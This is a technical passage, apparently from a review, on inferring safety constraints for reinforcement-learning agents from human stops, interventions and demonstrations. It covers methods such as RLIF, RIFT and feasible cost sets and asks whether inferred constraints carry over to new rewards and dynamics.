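Pronovost and colleagues show the consequences in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must touch down on a landing area. Their simulated supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. The agents trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which avoids every stop but doesn't complete the task. Their behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as expected when many policies avoid stops equally well.

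To measure this problem, Pronovost and colleagues define the *informativeness* of a supervisor's stops through the largest difference in true reward r* between two policies on the face F:

$$\text{gap}=\max_{\rho,\rho'\in F}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a)$$

Stops are more informative when the gap is smaller. In the three-route example, suppose that A and B are forbidden and that the machine can also stand at the front door all day, for a reward of −10. The supervisor stops trips towards A or B but has no safety reason to stop the machine for standing still. The machine can therefore take the third route, for a reward of −4, or stand still without being stopped, and the gap between their rewards is 6 points per trip.

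If the gap is small, an agent that avoids stops will do nearly as well as the best policy on the face, whichever one it learns. If the face contains more than one occupancy measure, no rule for choosing among them is best for every task, because for any choice, another scores higher under some reward function. The gap depends on the true reward, so a designer who doesn't know that reward can't calculate the gap from the stops.

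### Staying close to a prior policy

The agent therefore needs some other source of information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues use a *prior policy* π₀, which can already do part of the task, perhaps because it learned from demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises the agent both for stops and for departing from the prior:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-h(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

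The Kullback–Leibler divergence here compares the agent's choices with the prior's, and the weight ω is small, typically 0.001.

Suppose the prior policy takes the route through A on 40 percent of trips, the route through B on 5 percent and the third route on 50 percent, and stands still on the remaining 5 percent. Once the stops have ruled out A and B, RIFT keeps the ten-to-one ratio between the third route and standing still, so the machine takes the third route about 91 percent of the time. RLIF's learning algorithm instead rewards randomness, which would split the trips equally between the two.

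For any ω above zero, the best policy under this objective never has more expected stops than the prior, and it has fewer unless the prior is already on the face. With RLIF, a bonus for randomness that is too large can increase the number of stops. RIFT's guarantee covers only the number of stops, and how well the agent does the task depends on what the prior policy has learned.

The experiments used optimal policies as simulated supervisors. RIFT did better than RLIF across several robots and levels of informativeness, especially when the stops were uninformative and the prior was good. Pronovost and colleagues also made the supervisor less reliable. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the trained agent succeeded.

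| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delays or mistakes | 62–66 | 99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Misses 80 percent of the steps that call for a stop | 31 | 99 |
| Wrongly stops 80 percent of good runs | 47 | 92 |
| Wrongly stops 99 percent of good runs | 59 | 61 |

RLIF's figures are uncertain, mostly by ±15 to 25 percentage points, but the collapse at a delay of 32 steps is clear. A late stop assigns the −1 penalty to an action that may be unrelated to the problem. Missed stops do less harm to RIFT, because missing 80 percent of them only reduces the average penalty from 1 to 0.2, which is still large compared with ω. False alarms are worse because they end the run, so the agent rarely reaches the later parts of the task.

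The comparison favours RIFT in one respect, because the priors came from imitating the same optimal policy that supplied the stops and so contained good information about the task. RLIF started from the same priors but had nothing to keep it near them. Another test used a prior trained only to avoid stops. That prior succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. Staying close to a prior helps only if the prior contains information that the stops don't.

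RIFT is also only as safe as the supervisor's rule. When the rule covered only the lander's horizontal motion, some RIFT agents avoided stops but crashed into the ground. With a stricter rule that forbade even some of the expert's descents, RIFT agents learned to approach very slowly and to circle back for another attempt if the first failed, which neither the expert nor the prior had done.

### Silence as approval

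In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed learning both from when a supervisor intervenes and from when the supervisor doesn't. They assume the supervisor considers some set of states and actions good enough. While the robot stays in this set, the supervisor doesn't intervene, even if the supervisor would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves the set, the supervisor takes over and steers it back.

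The method learns a score for each state and action, where lower is better, from three kinds of evidence:

- The early part of the robot's run before an intervention was good enough, so its scores should be at most a threshold B.
- The last part was bad, so its scores should be above B.
- The supervisor's own actions during the intervention should score lower than the alternatives.

If the robot drives for 50 steps before the supervisor takes over and the designer counts the last fifth of them as bad, the first 40 steps are labeled good and the last ten are labeled bad. The robot then always takes the action with the lowest score. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

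Silence is stronger evidence here than in the probabilistic model, where a silent step only makes a high cost less likely. Still, it shows only that the supervisor could tolerate the robot's action, not that the action was the best one. The robot learns how to act from the supervisor's corrections. A plain stop button leaves only silence and stops as evidence, and a car that never moves would satisfy both if the supervisor tolerated it.

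Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, object that the boundary between good and bad steps needs careful tuning. Their method assigns +1 to the person's actions and −1 to the robot actions they overrode, then uses ordinary value learning to spread these values to the steps where the person didn't intervene. In simulated driving, it completed more of the task than Spencer and colleagues' method and needed fewer interventions. It also trained two real robots, one with four legs and one with wheels, within 15 minutes. The tasks were to move forward without collisions and to follow a person.

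### Stops triggered by a program

Demonstrations can also replace the supervisor. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) records which states a demonstrator visits and automatically ends the run when the agent leaves them. Unlike in RLIF and RIFT, the agent is trained on the task reward, which is between 0 and 1 per step. Stops need no separate penalty because the agent loses the reward it could still have earned.

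When Pronovost and colleagues treated a stop as the true end of a run, this loss was enough to teach their agents to avoid stops, even without the −1 penalty, and the success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore treats a stopped run as cut short and still counts the estimated value of the next state.

If the program forbids only states that the demonstrator never visits, the best remaining policy earns at least as much as the demonstrator. If it also forbids states that the demonstrator visits occasionally, the loss is at most the length of the run times the sum of those states' visit probabilities. If a run lasts 100 steps and those probabilities sum to 0.02, the agent loses at most 2 of a possible 100 points.

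In a slippery grid world, Ainsworth and colleagues forbade the half of the states that the demonstrator was least likely to visit. This made learning much faster and barely affected the final reward. In one test, ten demonstrations were enough to choose the states well. With the half-cheetah, many agents trained without stops ended up moving upside down. The program prevented this by ending any run in which a measurement went outside the range seen in the demonstrator's runs.

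The program was meant to speed up learning and has no information about danger. It stops the agent for anything unfamiliar, so a stop is not evidence of a hazard. It also lets the agent stand at the starting point forever, since every demonstration begins there, but the task reward gives the agent a reason to move. Ainsworth and colleagues also suggest ending the run if the agent visits a state more often than the demonstrator did.

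More recent programs intervene to help the robot finish its task. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a program learns when to take control from a robot that is still in training, based on the expected task reward and cost of intervening. Across five real tasks, the robot succeeded 90 percent of the time with a human intervention rate of 0.8 percent, compared with 84 percent and 54 percent when a person did all the supervising. The person could still override the robot for safety, so their interventions had a different meaning from the program's.

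### What real supervisors react to

A person's interventions can mix the two meanings. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, all eight participants tended to take over when progress stalled, and this held in all three simulated tasks. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. After a correcting action, the task would take on average 3.16 times as long to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in the demonstrations. About 30 percent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

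These figures support Luo and colleagues' decision not to treat corrections as ideal behaviour. But "better" here means closer to finishing the task. A person who slowly moved the arm away from something fragile would get a poor score, so the figures can't show whether the corrections made the robot safer.

RLIF also assumes that people intervene when the robot's current action is bad, but the data fit this assumption less well. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested several rules for predicting takeovers in recordings they had set aside. *Precision* is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and *recall* is the share of takeovers that the rule predicted.

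| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |
| The current action is bad | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress is too small | 18% | 61% |

Stalling is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. The instructions may also have encouraged this pattern, because participants were supposed to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

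In a separate test, four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available. The tasks, operators and training budgets differed from those in the peg experiment, so this result doesn't contradict RLIF's success there. But if a person intervenes because the agent has made little progress for a long time, a penalty on the last action is partly misplaced, as it is when a person stops the agent late.

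Stops made out of impatience mislead an observer who reads every intervention as a safety judgement, but they can help an agent that only has to avoid stops. A supervisor who loses patience with a hovering lander and stops it penalizes hovering. In the three-route example, if the supervisor stops the machine for standing at the front door, only the third route avoids a stop, and the gap shrinks from 6 to zero. With a separate "stuck" button for impatient stops, a designer could still train the agent on both signals while leaving those stops out of the safety constraint.

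## Which constraints the evidence can tell apart

Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations, just as many policies can avoid every stop. More data removes only some of this ambiguity. A constraint is *identifiable* if unlimited evidence would single it out.

Suppose the person never takes the fourth route, through a place D with a reward of −6. A perfect optimiser would prefer the third route whether or not D was forbidden, so even a million recorded walks would contain no evidence about a ban on D. If only A and B were forbidden, a noisily rational person would take the fourth route about 12 percent of the time, so the probability that a hundred walks would all avoid D would be about three in a million.

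Whether the observer can identify D therefore depends on how they think the person chooses. Even under the noisy model, the observer can learn little about whether very unattractive places are forbidden. If the fourth route had a reward of −20, an unrestricted person would take it about once in nine million walks.

### Ambiguity that more data can't remove

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, call constraint inference "inherently ill-posed" because several constraints can explain an expert's preferences equally well. One reason is that people may be unable to visit one place without also visiting another. If everyone who enters a certain alley has to walk through to its far end, banning the entrance has the same effect on behaviour as banning the far end. The same problem can make it hard to distinguish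 a harmful state from the states that inevitably lead to it, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* discusses.

Soft constraints are also ambiguous in scale, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget in advance. If the cost c at A rises from 1 to 10 and the budget from 0.1 to 1, the Lagrange multiplier λ falls from 2 to 0.2, and the penalty for a visit, λc, stays at 2. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified approach that learns this product as a single term. The zero point of the cost is arbitrary too. If a task never ends, adding 1 to the cost of every step raises every policy's discounted total cost by 1/(1 − γ), and raising the budget by the same amount cancels the change.

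The ambiguity of scale is harmless as long as a designer uses the inferred cost only with the budget used to infer it. It matters if the designer combines the cost with a budget from another source, such as a legal limit on the expected number of collisions, because an inferred cost of 10 per visit doesn't mean ten collisions.

### The set of costs that explain the behaviour

An observer can describe all the explanations instead of choosing one. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2025) study the *feasible cost set*, which contains every cost function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, given a known reward and budget.

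Their description of the set uses *advantages*. The reward advantage of an action is how much more reward the demonstrator would expect from taking that action once and then returning to their usual policy. The cost advantage is the same comparison for cost. Every action in every state falls into one of three cases:

| Action | Reward advantage | Required cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes it | Any | Zero |
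| The demonstrator doesn't take it, and it would earn more | Positive | Positive |
| The demonstrator doesn't take it, and it wouldn't earn more | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

If the constraint is hard and the person always takes the third route, that route must have a cost of zero. The routes through A and B have reward advantages of 2 and 1, so each must have a positive cost, or the person could have earned more reward by taking it. The sizes of these costs are unknown. The route through D has a reward advantage of −2, so the third case gives it a cost of zero.

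This last conclusion comes from the decision to include only costs that are needed to explain the behaviour, not from the data, since a cost of 100 at D would explain the same walks. That decision is a version of the preference for small constraints that Scobee and Sastry also required. In a conference poster about their work, Yue, Li and Liu say more cautiously that if a policy earns no more than the expert's, the constraints "may or may not be violated". An agent that treats a zero in the third case as permission could enter a hazard that no demonstrator had a reason to approach.

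The three cases can be combined into one formula:

$$c(s,a)=\zeta(s,a)\,A^{r}(s,a)+V^{c}(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^{c}(s')\big]$$

Here A^r is the reward advantage, and V^c(s) is the demonstrator's expected future cost from state s. The factor ζ is never negative, and is positive wherever A^r is positive. Because ζ can differ for every action, the data don't show whether A is worse than B. The other two terms can move a cost from one step to another, for example from the end of a street to its entrance, without changing which policy is best. Under a hard constraint, these two terms disappear if the demonstrator can stay safe no matter which state it starts in.

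### Where the description breaks down

The result assumes that the constraint is hard or that the demonstrator never chooses at random. Many demonstrators with a soft constraint do sometimes choose at random, so the result doesn't cover them. For example, when the cost at A is 1 and the budget is 0.1, the best policy goes through A on one trip in ten. Its average cost is 0.1, but its two routes have costs of 1 and 0. The first case in the table requires both routes to have the average cost, so it would exclude the true cost function.

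Under a soft constraint, the conditions don't guarantee that a demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, even if the demonstrator never randomises. Suppose the budget is 1 and the person always goes through B, which has a cost of 1. A has a cost of 1.1 and the third route has a cost of 0. All three conditions hold, but a person who went through A on ten trips out of eleven and took the third route on the other would also have an average cost of 1, and their average reward would be about −2.2 instead of −3. The conditions apply to one action at a time, so they don't account for offsetting a high-cost action with a low-cost one.

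For soft constraints, then, a candidate cost must pass the second case, which is a reliable test, but passing all three cases doesn't show that the candidate explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

### How much data it takes to find the set

Yue, Li and Liu also study how quickly an agent can estimate the feasible set by exploring. In every state it reaches, the agent sees where its action leads and which action the demonstrator would choose. This is much more information than a fixed set of recordings provides, because the demonstrator has to be available to say what they would do even in states they would never visit.

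Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that is enough is

$$n\ \approx\ \frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6}\left(\frac{C_{\max}}{\eta}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

where |𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions, C_max and R_max are the largest possible cost and reward, and η is the tolerated error. Δ is the smallest reward advantage, positive or negative, that isn't zero. Halving Δ quadruples the bound, because the agent needs precise estimates to tell whether an unused action would have earned slightly more or slightly less. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a million. These are worst-case figures, and an actual task may need far fewer samples.

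The guarantee covers how accurately the set of costs is estimated, not which cost in it is the true one. With high probability, every cost in the true set has a close match in the estimated set, and the reverse also holds. More samples make the estimated set more accurate, but they don't reduce it to a single cost.

Yue, Li and Liu propose two exploration strategies, BEAR and PCSE. BEAR keeps an upper bound on the cost error for each state and action, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. It then trains an exploration policy with this bound as the reward, so the agent explores where the cost estimates are least certain. PCSE uses the same bounds but considers only policies that could plausibly be optimal. Their estimated cost must be within the budget plus a margin for error, and their estimated reward must be high enough that a constraint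 might explain why the demonstrator doesn't use them. This keeps the agent from exploring parts of the environment that no good policy would visit.

In tests on four small grids, PCSE needed fewer samples than BEAR and four standard exploration methods, including random exploration. On two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, even though the agent's performance approached the expert's. The missing constraints covered places that didn't affect the expert's best route, like D in the walking example.

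An agent that doesn't yet know the constraint can violate it while exploring. PCSE's limit on estimated cost helps only once the estimates are reasonably good. These exploration strategies are therefore better suited to a simulator than to a real street.

### Rewards that absorb constraints

All of this assumes the reward is known. If it isn't, the person's detour around A could mean that A is forbidden or that they dislike it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the reward is unknown.

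*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without constraints, the behaviour of a noisily rational person reveals the reward only up to *potential shaping*. Shaping adds a bonus in one place and subtracts it in another. For example, ignoring discounting, a bonus of 1 for turning into a street and a penalty of 1 for leaving it cancel out if everyone who turns in also leaves. Such bonuses don't change anyone's choices, so behaviour can't reveal them.

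Constraints make the ambiguity worse. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the example of a person who repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. A noisily rational person would choose the better action 88 percent of the time, but a constraint caps that rate at 75 percent, so the person chooses it 75 percent of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the cap infers a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because any larger difference would produce the same behavior.

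In general, the rewards that explain a noisily rational demonstrator are

$$r(s,a)=\beta'\ln\pi_E(a\mid s)+\text{shaping}+\sum_i\xi_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, β′ measures how randomly they choose, and the sum includes only constraints whose budget is fully used. A constraint with budget to spare doesn't add any ambiguity. The noise matters here too. Under some other models of behaviour, a person may never take an inferior action, and the observer then can't tell how bad that action is, even without a constraint.

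### When the reward has to work elsewhere

An ambiguity that has no effect on the original task can matter on a new one. In the two-action example, reward differences of 1.1, 2 and 5 all fit the original behaviour perfectly. If the cap disappears, a person whose true reward difference is 2 will choose the better action 88 percent of the time. An agent that learned a difference of 1.1 will still choose it 75 percent of the time, and one that learned a difference of 5 will choose it more than 99 percent of the time.

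Shaping causes a similar problem when the environment's dynamics change. If the turn into the street now fails half the time, an agent can collect the bonus for turning even when the turn fails, and it avoids the penalty for leaving the street because it never entered.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under their assumptions about noise, all the inferred rewards lead to the same behaviour for every small change in the environment's dynamics and every possible budget if and only if the observer has identified the reward up to a constant added everywhere. Behaviour in a single environment isn't enough to identify the reward this precisely if there is more than one state and the reward can take any form.

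The observer can avoid this problem by limiting the reward to a weighted sum of known features. If no combination of those features looks like shaping, a constraint's cost, or a mixture of the two, the demonstrations identify the weights exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas, then removed the restrictions. The table shows the difference between the agent's and the expert's occupancy measures, on a scale from 0 to 2.

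| Where the reward may lie | Learner knows the constraints | Difference with restrictions | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cells only | Yes | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Any cell | Yes | 0.000002 | 0.021 |
| Edge cells only | No | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Any cell | No | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The learner received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so lack of data can't explain these errors. When the learner knew the constraints, allowing a reward in any cell had almost no effect until those constraints were removed. Ignoring the constraints was much more damaging, because the learned reward then had to reproduce their effect.

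### What this means for inferring constraints

The theorem concerns an unknown reward under known constraints, so it doesn't imply that an observer must know a cost function up to a constant before an agent can reuse that function. For a hard constraint, the size of a positive cost doesn't matter.

If the reward is known, the reward formula can also be rearranged to find λc, the total amount the constraint subtracts from the reward, from a noisily rational person's behaviour, up to shaping. In the two-action example, the known reward difference is 2 and the behaviour implies a difference of 1.1, so the constraint must account for the remaining 0.9. As with the ten recorded trips, that 0.9 could be a fixed penalty or the multiplier of a cap.

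The results show a danger in learning the "known" reward from earlier behaviour, which the constraint may already have shaped. Suppose people were already under the cap, and the observer, not knowing this, infers a reward difference of 1.1 from their choices. When the observer then looks for constraints, this reward predicts that people will choose the better action 75 percent of the time. They do, so the observer finds no constraint. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by recording people before the obstacle was there.

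Lindner and colleagues proved that, in some problems, any reward that explains a safe demonstrator's behaviour without invoking a constraint also makes an unsafe policy optimal. One example is the perfect optimiser who goes through A on one trip in ten. Any reward that explains this mixture also makes it optimal to go through A every time.

They also proved that a single penalty shared by two tasks may not exist, even if both rewards are known. Suppose that going through A gains 2 points on an ordinary trip and 10 on an urgent one, and that a budget limits visits to one trip in ten on each task. The penalty would have to be exactly 2 for the ordinary task and exactly 10 for the urgent one. Demonstrations of either task alone would be consistent with a fixed penalty, but demonstrations of both would rule one out, so a variety of tasks can also help in this way.

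### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer can narrow the set of possible constraints by assuming their form. If the only unknown is a speed limit, one driver who holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road is enough to find it. If the constraint is a neural network that can represent any boundary, the same drive locates only one piece of that boundary. Besides using invented violations, the method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* penalises neural constraints whose value is far from zero at the demonstrated moves. That penalty favours boundaries close to the demonstrations, which is sensible for drivers who drive close to a limit but misleading for those who stay far from it.

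Assuming the wrong form of constraint is worse than assuming a vague one because the observer may not notice the mistake. If a driver holds 100 km/h to save fuel, an observer looking for a speed limit will still infer a limit of 100 km/h.

Prior probabilities are a gentler way to add information. An observer who thinks that most streets are open could start with a 5 percent chance that D is forbidden instead of 50 percent. Walks that would avoid D even if it were allowed barely change this figure, so the observer needs another source for it, such as a map of known hazards.

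### Asking for the right demonstrations

An observer who can request demonstrations can aim them at whatever is still uncertain. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Qiu, Chiu and Chou, does this with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that is narrow near the data and wide far from them. The learner knows how the system moves and that the demonstrator prefers short, smooth paths. It repeats these steps:

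1. Use the optimality conditions to find where the existing demonstrations press against the constraint. These points lie on the boundary, and the conditions also show which way the boundary faces.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the points and draw several plausible constraints from it.
3. On the boundary of each plausible constraint, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal such that the best safe path between them will probably touch the boundary near that point.
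5. Collect the new demonstrations and start again.

Step 4 depends on the shape of the obstacle. If it bulges outwards, the method places the start and goal on either side of the bulge, so the demonstrator has to go around it. If it curves inwards, the method places them along a line perpendicular to the boundary. The shape isn't known yet, so the learner requests both kinds of demonstration.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the percentage of test points that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

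| System | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96 | 97.88 |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100.00 | 99.12 |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56 | 94.92 |
| Quadcopter | 99.19 | 94.23 |

For the quadcopter, the share of misclassified points fell from 5.8 to 0.8 percent. In the unicycle tests, the improvement was mainly near the boundaries, where mistakes matter most for a robot passing close by. The method also did better with a simulated and a real seven-jointed robot arm, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the arm because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

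An optimisation program produced the demonstrations, so these tests don't show how well the method copes with people who take imperfect paths. The method might also ask a person to do something unsafe, because the chosen starts and goals need only a 55 percent estimated probability of being safe, or 30 percent for some of them. A human demonstrator would therefore have to be free to refuse.

No one passes through D on the way to somewhere else, so ordinary walks can't show whether it is off limits. An observer could find out by asking the person to deliver a parcel there and seeing whether they agree or say that D is off limits.

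Stop signals can provide evidence about such places without a special request. A half-trained machine enters many places that a sensible walker would never visit, and a supervisor who knows that D is dangerous will probably stop the machine on its way there.

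## Whether inferred constraints carry over to new rewards and dynamics

An inferred constraint is most useful when an agent has to do something that nobody demonstrated. For example, a delivery company might learn where its drivers refuse to go, then want a robot to respect the same limits on different errands or in a heavier van. The new errands change the reward, and the heavier van changes the dynamics, meaning how the vehicle responds to each action. A constraint that is still correct for the new errands can be wrong for the heavier van.

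### Learning a penalty instead of a constraint

Many neural-network methods search for three things at once: a cost function, a Lagrange multiplier and a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the search for the multiplier is unnecessary. The agent's behaviour depends only on the product λc, so a program can fix λ at 1 and learn the product directly:

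$$\max_{c}\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\min_{\pi}\big[J^{\pi_E}(r-\lambda c)-J^{\pi}(r-\lambda c)\big]=\max_{c}\min_{\pi}\big[J^{\pi_E}(r-c)-J^{\pi}(r-c)\big]$$

The two sides are equal if every positive multiple of a candidate cost function is also a candidate. Malik's network doesn't meet this condition, because its outputs stay between 0 and 1, and doubling a cost of 0.8 gives 1.6. The right-hand side is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with c as a correction to the reward.

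Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's five simulated robots, with five training runs each. They added three refinements. One pulls the penalty towards zero wherever the demonstrator went, another estimates future reward and future penalties with separate networks, and the third occasionally resets part of the penalty estimator. They measured how often a run contained a violation and how much reward the agent earned before its first one. They summarised each measure with four statistics, including the mean and the median. The penalty method did significantly better than Malik's on all four statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations.

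The results for individual robots are less clear. For three of the five, some version of the penalty method earned clearly more reward with a similar violation rate, and for the other two the confidence intervals overlapped. The two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, and when Hugessen and colleagues ran Malik's method with their own algorithm, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently. The tests therefore show that the simpler method is competitive, but not that dropping the multiplier caused the improvement.

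Theory also gives a reason to expect faster learning. Yue and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs when the learner can query every state and action. Ignoring constants, the bound for explicit constraints is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. A program that infers a constraint must estimate whether each unused action would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice, which adds error. Since these are upper bounds, the actual gap on a given task may be much smaller.

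### When the rewards change

A penalty can fail when the agent gets a new task. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an unsafe route earns a reward of 2 and a safe route earns 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe one. If the program learns a penalty of 1.5 for the unsafe place, the unsafe route scores 0.5, so the agent also takes the safe one.

In the new setting, the unsafe route earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same correction lowers the unsafe route's score to 1.0, which is still higher than the safe route's, so the agent takes the unsafe route. A hard constraint still forbids that route, regardless of its reward.

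| | Unsafe route | Unsafe route with correction | Safe route | Choice with correction | Choice with hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| New rewards | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Unsafe | Safe |

A penalty works only if it exceeds the extra reward from taking the unsafe route, which grew from 1 to 2. A penalty of 1.5 is therefore no longer enough. A penalty of 100 would still work, but both values fit the original demonstrations equally well, and the training loop stops raising the penalty once the agent behaves like the demonstrator.

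Even a change of units can be enough. In a second example, an agent walks up a column of cells to a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.7. One cell in the column is forbidden, and the safe path goes around it. With a correction of −3 in that cell, going straight scores −3 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.9 at the fork, and the detour scores 0.7 × 3.43 = 2.4.

Yue and colleagues then doubled the goal's value and made moves from four cells less reliable, after which going straight on scored 6.8 and the detour 4.0. Doubling the goal's value alone is enough to make going straight on score higher, by 6.8 to 4.8. Once the goal is worth more than about 12, the penalty is too small to make the detour the better choice. But doubling the goal's value doesn't change which safe path is best, because the goal is the only source of reward. An engineer who rescaled the reward for convenience could disable the penalty without noticing.

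The researchers ran larger tests on four 7-by-7 grids. The goal was worth 1 during inference and 2, 7, 7 or 15 afterwards, depending on the grid, and the chance of a random move rose from 5 to 10 percent. The penalties took less training to learn but led to violations in the new settings. With the inferred constraints, the agent's cost fell towards zero and its reward approached the expert's. For a half-cheetah robot, raising the reward by 10 percent and adding noise to its observations made the penalty method unsafe, while the inferred constraint was less affected.

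The goal stayed in the same place in all these tests. They show that an explicit constraint still holds when the reward is larger, which is easier than holding when the reward leads the agent to new places.

### Only places that were tempting before

The safety guarantee for explicit constraints depends on an overlap between the old setting and the new one. Yue and colleagues define the overlap using reward advantages:

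$$G=\{(s,a):A^{r}_{\text{old}}(s,a)>0\}\ \cap\ \{(s,a):A^{r}_{\text{new}}(s,a)>0\}$$

An action belongs to the set G if it would earn more reward than the demonstrator's usual behaviour in both settings. The researchers assume that G isn't empty and prove that, if the constraint is hard and the estimation error is small enough, the inferred cost keeps the agent from taking any action in G.

In the three-route example, A and B belong to G for every new trip on which they are still tempting shortcuts. D isn't in G because it was never worth visiting, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new trip that offers a large reward for going through D.

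A constraint that forbids everything unfamiliar would also pass the safety test, so Yue and colleagues separately bound how much reward the agent can lose in a new setting. The bound grows with the error in the inferred cost and with the difference between the old and new dynamics. It is useful mainly as a qualitative statement, because one of its constants exceeds 10¹⁵ with four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 after subtracting penalties, and an equal weight on randomness.

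Under a soft constraint, the size of the cost matters again, and the guarantee is weaker. An explicit cost still has an advantage over a reward correction when only the reward changes, because the reward doesn't affect whether a given policy is within budget. Yue and colleagues tested this with a budget of 0.015 by raising the goal's value from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The reward correction was safe up to 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the inferred cost was safe at every value.

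New dynamics can also cause an agent that relies on the inferred cost to violate the true constraint. Ignoring discounting, suppose a visit to a dangerous cell has a true cost of 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the demonstrator never walks straight through. An inferred cost of 0.85 explains this equally well. If the step into the cell starts to fail one time in ten, the agent estimates the expected cost of the direct route as 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is within budget, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over budget.

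For soft constraints, the researchers prove full safety within the overlap only when the dynamics stay the same and the demonstrator's best policy is still optimal. Under those conditions, an agent could simply copy the demonstrator.

### Turning a penalty back into a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues maintain that learning a penalty loses nothing. A designer can use the learned function as the cost in a constrained problem and solve for a new multiplier for each new task. In the two-route example, the correction of −1.5 becomes a cost of 1.5 at the unsafe place. With the new rewards, the agent takes the safe route once the multiplier λ exceeds 1.33, because the unsafe route is then worth less than the safe one (2.5 − 1.5λ < 0.5).

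The two papers are mostly compatible. Yue and colleagues kept the penalty fixed when the task changed, whereas Hugessen and colleagues propose recalculating its weight. The failure comes from reusing a fixed penalty, so a designer can avoid it by recalculating the weight and still keep the faster training.

But the conversion needs a learned cost function that assigns zero cost to safe states. If the function gives the walker's front door a cost of 0.01, a budget of zero rules out every trip. The designer has to choose a threshold below which costs don't count, or a positive budget, and either can allow a real violation. Hugessen and colleagues tested their agents only on the tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so their experiments don't show how well the conversion works.

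### When it is already too late

Even if the agent gives the inferred cost enough weight, the inferred constraint may not carry over to new dynamics, because it may describe what the demonstrator's vehicle could do as well as what is dangerous.

Suppose a car is driving towards a tree on a track too narrow to steer around it. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit the tree. If the car can brake at up to 5 m/s², it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. At that speed, a car 30 metres from the tree will hit it even if it brakes as hard as it can. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which the car can no longer avoid the tree. For this car, it includes every state in which the distance to the tree is less than v²/10.

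Engineers compute the tube from a function h(s) that measures the distance to the failure set and is negative inside it. Without outside disturbances, the value of a state is the smallest distance that the best possible driver would reach from there:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ h(s_t),\qquad \text{tube}=\{s: V(s)<0\}$$

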